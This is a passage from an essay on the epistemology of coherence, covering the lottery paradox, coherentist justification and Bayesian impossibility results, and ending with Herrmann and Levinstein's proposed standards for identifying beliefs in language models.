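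A set of verdicts is incoherent if some other set of verdicts on the same propositions would make no more mistakes in any possible situation and fewer in at least one.

Suppose that someone accepts both "Amsterdam is the capital" and "The Hague is the capital". Rejecting both would never be worse and would sometimes be better:

| Actual capital | Mistakes if we accept both | Mistakes if we reject both |
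|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1 | 1 |
| The Hague | 1 | 1 |
| Nijmegen | 2 | 0 |

Accepting both is therefore incoherent. The 101 lottery beliefs, by contrast, pass the test. Exactly one of them is false whichever ticket wins, and in a fair lottery each is more likely to be true than false. Reversing one or more of them would therefore increase the expected number of mistakes. For example, accepting that ticket 7 will win would raise it from 1 to 1.98. An alternative that never made more mistakes than the original beliefs could not have a higher expected number, so no alternative can show that the lottery beliefs are incoherent.

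The same argument applies whenever some probability distribution makes every accepted proposition more likely than not and every rejected one less likely than not. Fitelson notes in *Round Table on Coherence (Part II)* that the new requirement follows from the requirement to believe what the evidence supports. Someone who follows the evidence can therefore never violate the new requirement, although they would violate consistency in the lottery.

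Counting mistakes does not rule out accepting both a claim and its negation. Someone who accepts both "the train is blue" and "the train is not blue" makes exactly one mistake in every situation, but so does someone who rejects both. Fitelson's simplified model excludes accepting both because it treats believing "not p" as rejecting p, and nobody in the model can both accept and reject a proposition. The evidential requirement also excludes it, because a claim and its negation cannot both be more likely than not.

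The new requirement may be too weak. It can allow the earlier beliefs that a train will arrive at 8 or at 9, that it will not arrive at 8, and that it will not arrive at 9. If 8, 9 and 10 are equally likely, each belief has a probability of 2/3, so all three together meet the requirement. But few people would call it rational to believe all three after noticing the conflict.

We can make the test stricter by allowing people to suspend judgment and by penalising false beliefs more heavily. Suppose a true belief scores 1 point, a false one scores −9, and suspending judgment scores 0. The three train beliefs always include two truths and one falsehood, so they score 2 − 9 = −7, which is worse than suspending judgment on all of them. The lottery beliefs score 100 − 9 = 91. Suspending judgment about one ticket would make them consistent but lower the expected score to 90.1. Under this scoring,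 it makes sense to believe a claim only if its probability is above 90%. Each of the lottery beliefs meets that threshold, but the train beliefs do not.

### Small conflicts are harder to excuse

These examples suggest that the number of beliefs in a conflict matters. At least one belief in an inconsistent set must be false, so the chances that each is false must add up to at least 1. In a conflict among n beliefs, at least one therefore has a probability of at most 1 − 1/n:

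| Beliefs in the conflict | Highest possible probability of the weakest belief |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 11 | 91% |
| 101 | 99% |

If two beliefs are incompatible, at least one is at most 50% likely, so there is always a good reason to give one up. But if 101 beliefs are jointly inconsistent, each can still be at least 99% likely. A correct minus edge is therefore strong evidence that someone should revise a belief, while a conflict among very many beliefs may not be. But a signed graph misses cases where three beliefs conflict only when taken together, and these are almost as hard to excuse as direct contradictions.

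Makinson similarly suggests tolerating a known inconsistency if removing it would mean losing a lot and if even the smallest inconsistent subset is large. The size of the whole belief set doesn't matter for the second condition. A person with a million beliefs who accepts both "the train is blue" and "the train is not blue" still has an inconsistent subset of only two beliefs. Makinson admits that there is no natural cut-off for "large", but thinks the lottery example would be less convincing with a dozen tickets.

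The positions give different advice about the two kinds of conflict:

| Position | Two beliefs joined by a minus edge | A conflict among 101 beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency is always required | Give up at least one | Give up at least one, or suspend judgment on many |
| Kyburg | Give up at least one, since both cannot be highly probable | Keep them if each is highly probable, but do not combine them freely |
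| Easwaran and Fitelson | Give up at least one, since the evidence cannot support both | Keep them if the evidence supports each one |
| Lai | Can persist in separate fragments | Can persist in separate fragments |

### Is coherence evidence of truth?

Even if consistency isn't always required, a set of beliefs that fit together well might seem more likely to be true. Philosophers who accept a coherence theory of justification go further, holding that a belief is justified by its fit with a person's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that most modern supporters think coherence gives us reason to hold beliefs, not that it makes those beliefs true.

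Laurence BonJour's 1985 version of the coherence theory applies to whole systems of beliefs and requires a coherent system to be logically consistent. Taken literally, this means that an author who admits in a preface that the book contains some error could have no justified beliefs at all. A supporter who wants to avoid this result could treat consistency as a matter of degree.

The oldest objection is that a novel can be perfectly consistent without being true. If coherence is only a relation between beliefs, it is hard to see how it could show that they match the world. For any coherent system, there could also be an equally coherent one that is incompatible with it. Most supporters respond by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience, much as Thagard does with data priority. The justification then comes partly from experience.

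A more modest claim is that coherence can strengthen evidence that already has some value. When independent witnesses agree, for example, we trust them more than we would trust any one of them. But the impossibility results mentioned earlier apply even here. Bovens and Hartmann's proof uses pairs of sets in which the reliability of the witnesses determines which set is more likely to be true. The following numbers are invented, but show how this can happen. Two sets of three claims are equally likely to be entirely true before any witness speaks:

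| | None false | One false | Two false | All three false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 10% | 15% | 5% | 70% |
| Set B | 10% | 5% | 65% | 20% |

Now three independent witnesses each report one of the claims. Suppose first that a witness is one-tenth as likely to report a claim if it is false as if it is true. We multiply the chance of one false claim by 0.1, of two by 0.01, and of three by 0.001, and then divide the 10% by the new total. With less reliable witnesses, we use a larger multiplier:

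| How often witnesses report falsehoods, relative to truths | Chance that all of set A is true | Chance that all of set B is true |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as often | 86% | 90% |
| Half as often | 36% | 32% |
| Equally often | 10% | 10% |

Set B is more likely to be true than set A when the witnesses are good, and less likely when they are poor. A measure that ranks A as more coherent therefore gives the wrong order with good witnesses, and one that ranks B as more coherent gives the wrong order with poor ones. Ranking them as equally coherent is wrong in both cases, because their probabilities differ. In the last row the reports carry no information, so their coherence doesn't make them more likely to be true.

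Erik Olsson's proof needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. He compares cases in which the claim has different prior probabilities. He shows that, for any measure of coherence that distinguishes between such cases, the less coherent case is more likely to be true at some level of trust in the witnesses.

These results still leave room for coherence to be useful. Bovens and Hartmann argue in *Bayesian Epistemology* that the coherence theory needs only a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of sets unranked. Other philosophers have shown that, on some measures and in simple cases, greater coherence makes the sources more likely to be reliable. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a later proof that this holds for no measure in general. Consistency and accuracy are also separate goals in practice, since REFLEX made a model's answers much more consistent but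 hardly more accurate.

### Is some coherence needed to have beliefs at all?

Donald Davidson and David Lewis claimed that we cannot make sense of someone as having beliefs unless those beliefs are mostly coherent. This differs from the claim that people with inconsistent beliefs are irrational. Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes and wants. Many interpretations might fit Karl's movements and sounds, so we need principles for choosing between them. Under Davidson's principle of charity, we should look for an interpretation on which a person is largely rational and mostly right.

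Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, apply this idea to language models. They ask when a pattern in a model's internal activations counts as a belief, and propose four requirements:

- **Accuracy:** it should mostly match the truth on questions that the model should be able to answer.
- **Coherence:** full beliefs should be "logically consistent or near enough", and degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability.
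- **Uniformity:** it should work in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** it should help to determine what the model does.

A pattern can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree. Coherence also includes giving the same verdict on different wordings of a claim, and covering combinations of claims as well as single ones. We can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not accept both that it is even and that it is odd.

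Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that seemed to detect a model's beliefs. The probes were over 80% accurate on simple statements such as "Paris is the capital of France", but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the researchers added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France". The probes had apparently picked up some other feature that correlated with truth in the original statements.

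But coherence is not enough to identify beliefs. A model might represent which sentences are true in some other possible world, and that representation would be as coherent as one of the truth. A consistent novel raises the same problem. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore rely on two other criteria, accuracy and use, to help rule out such alternatives.

Their coherence requirement does not conflict with the lottery or preface paradox, because it asks only for approximate consistency. Lewis had three conflicting beliefs about Nassau Street, but they still counted as beliefs because they fitted well enough with the rest of what he thought and did. The version of Llama 2 trained only on implications is a harder case. It gave a statement and its negation the same truth value 99% of the time, so there is little reason to say that it believed either one.
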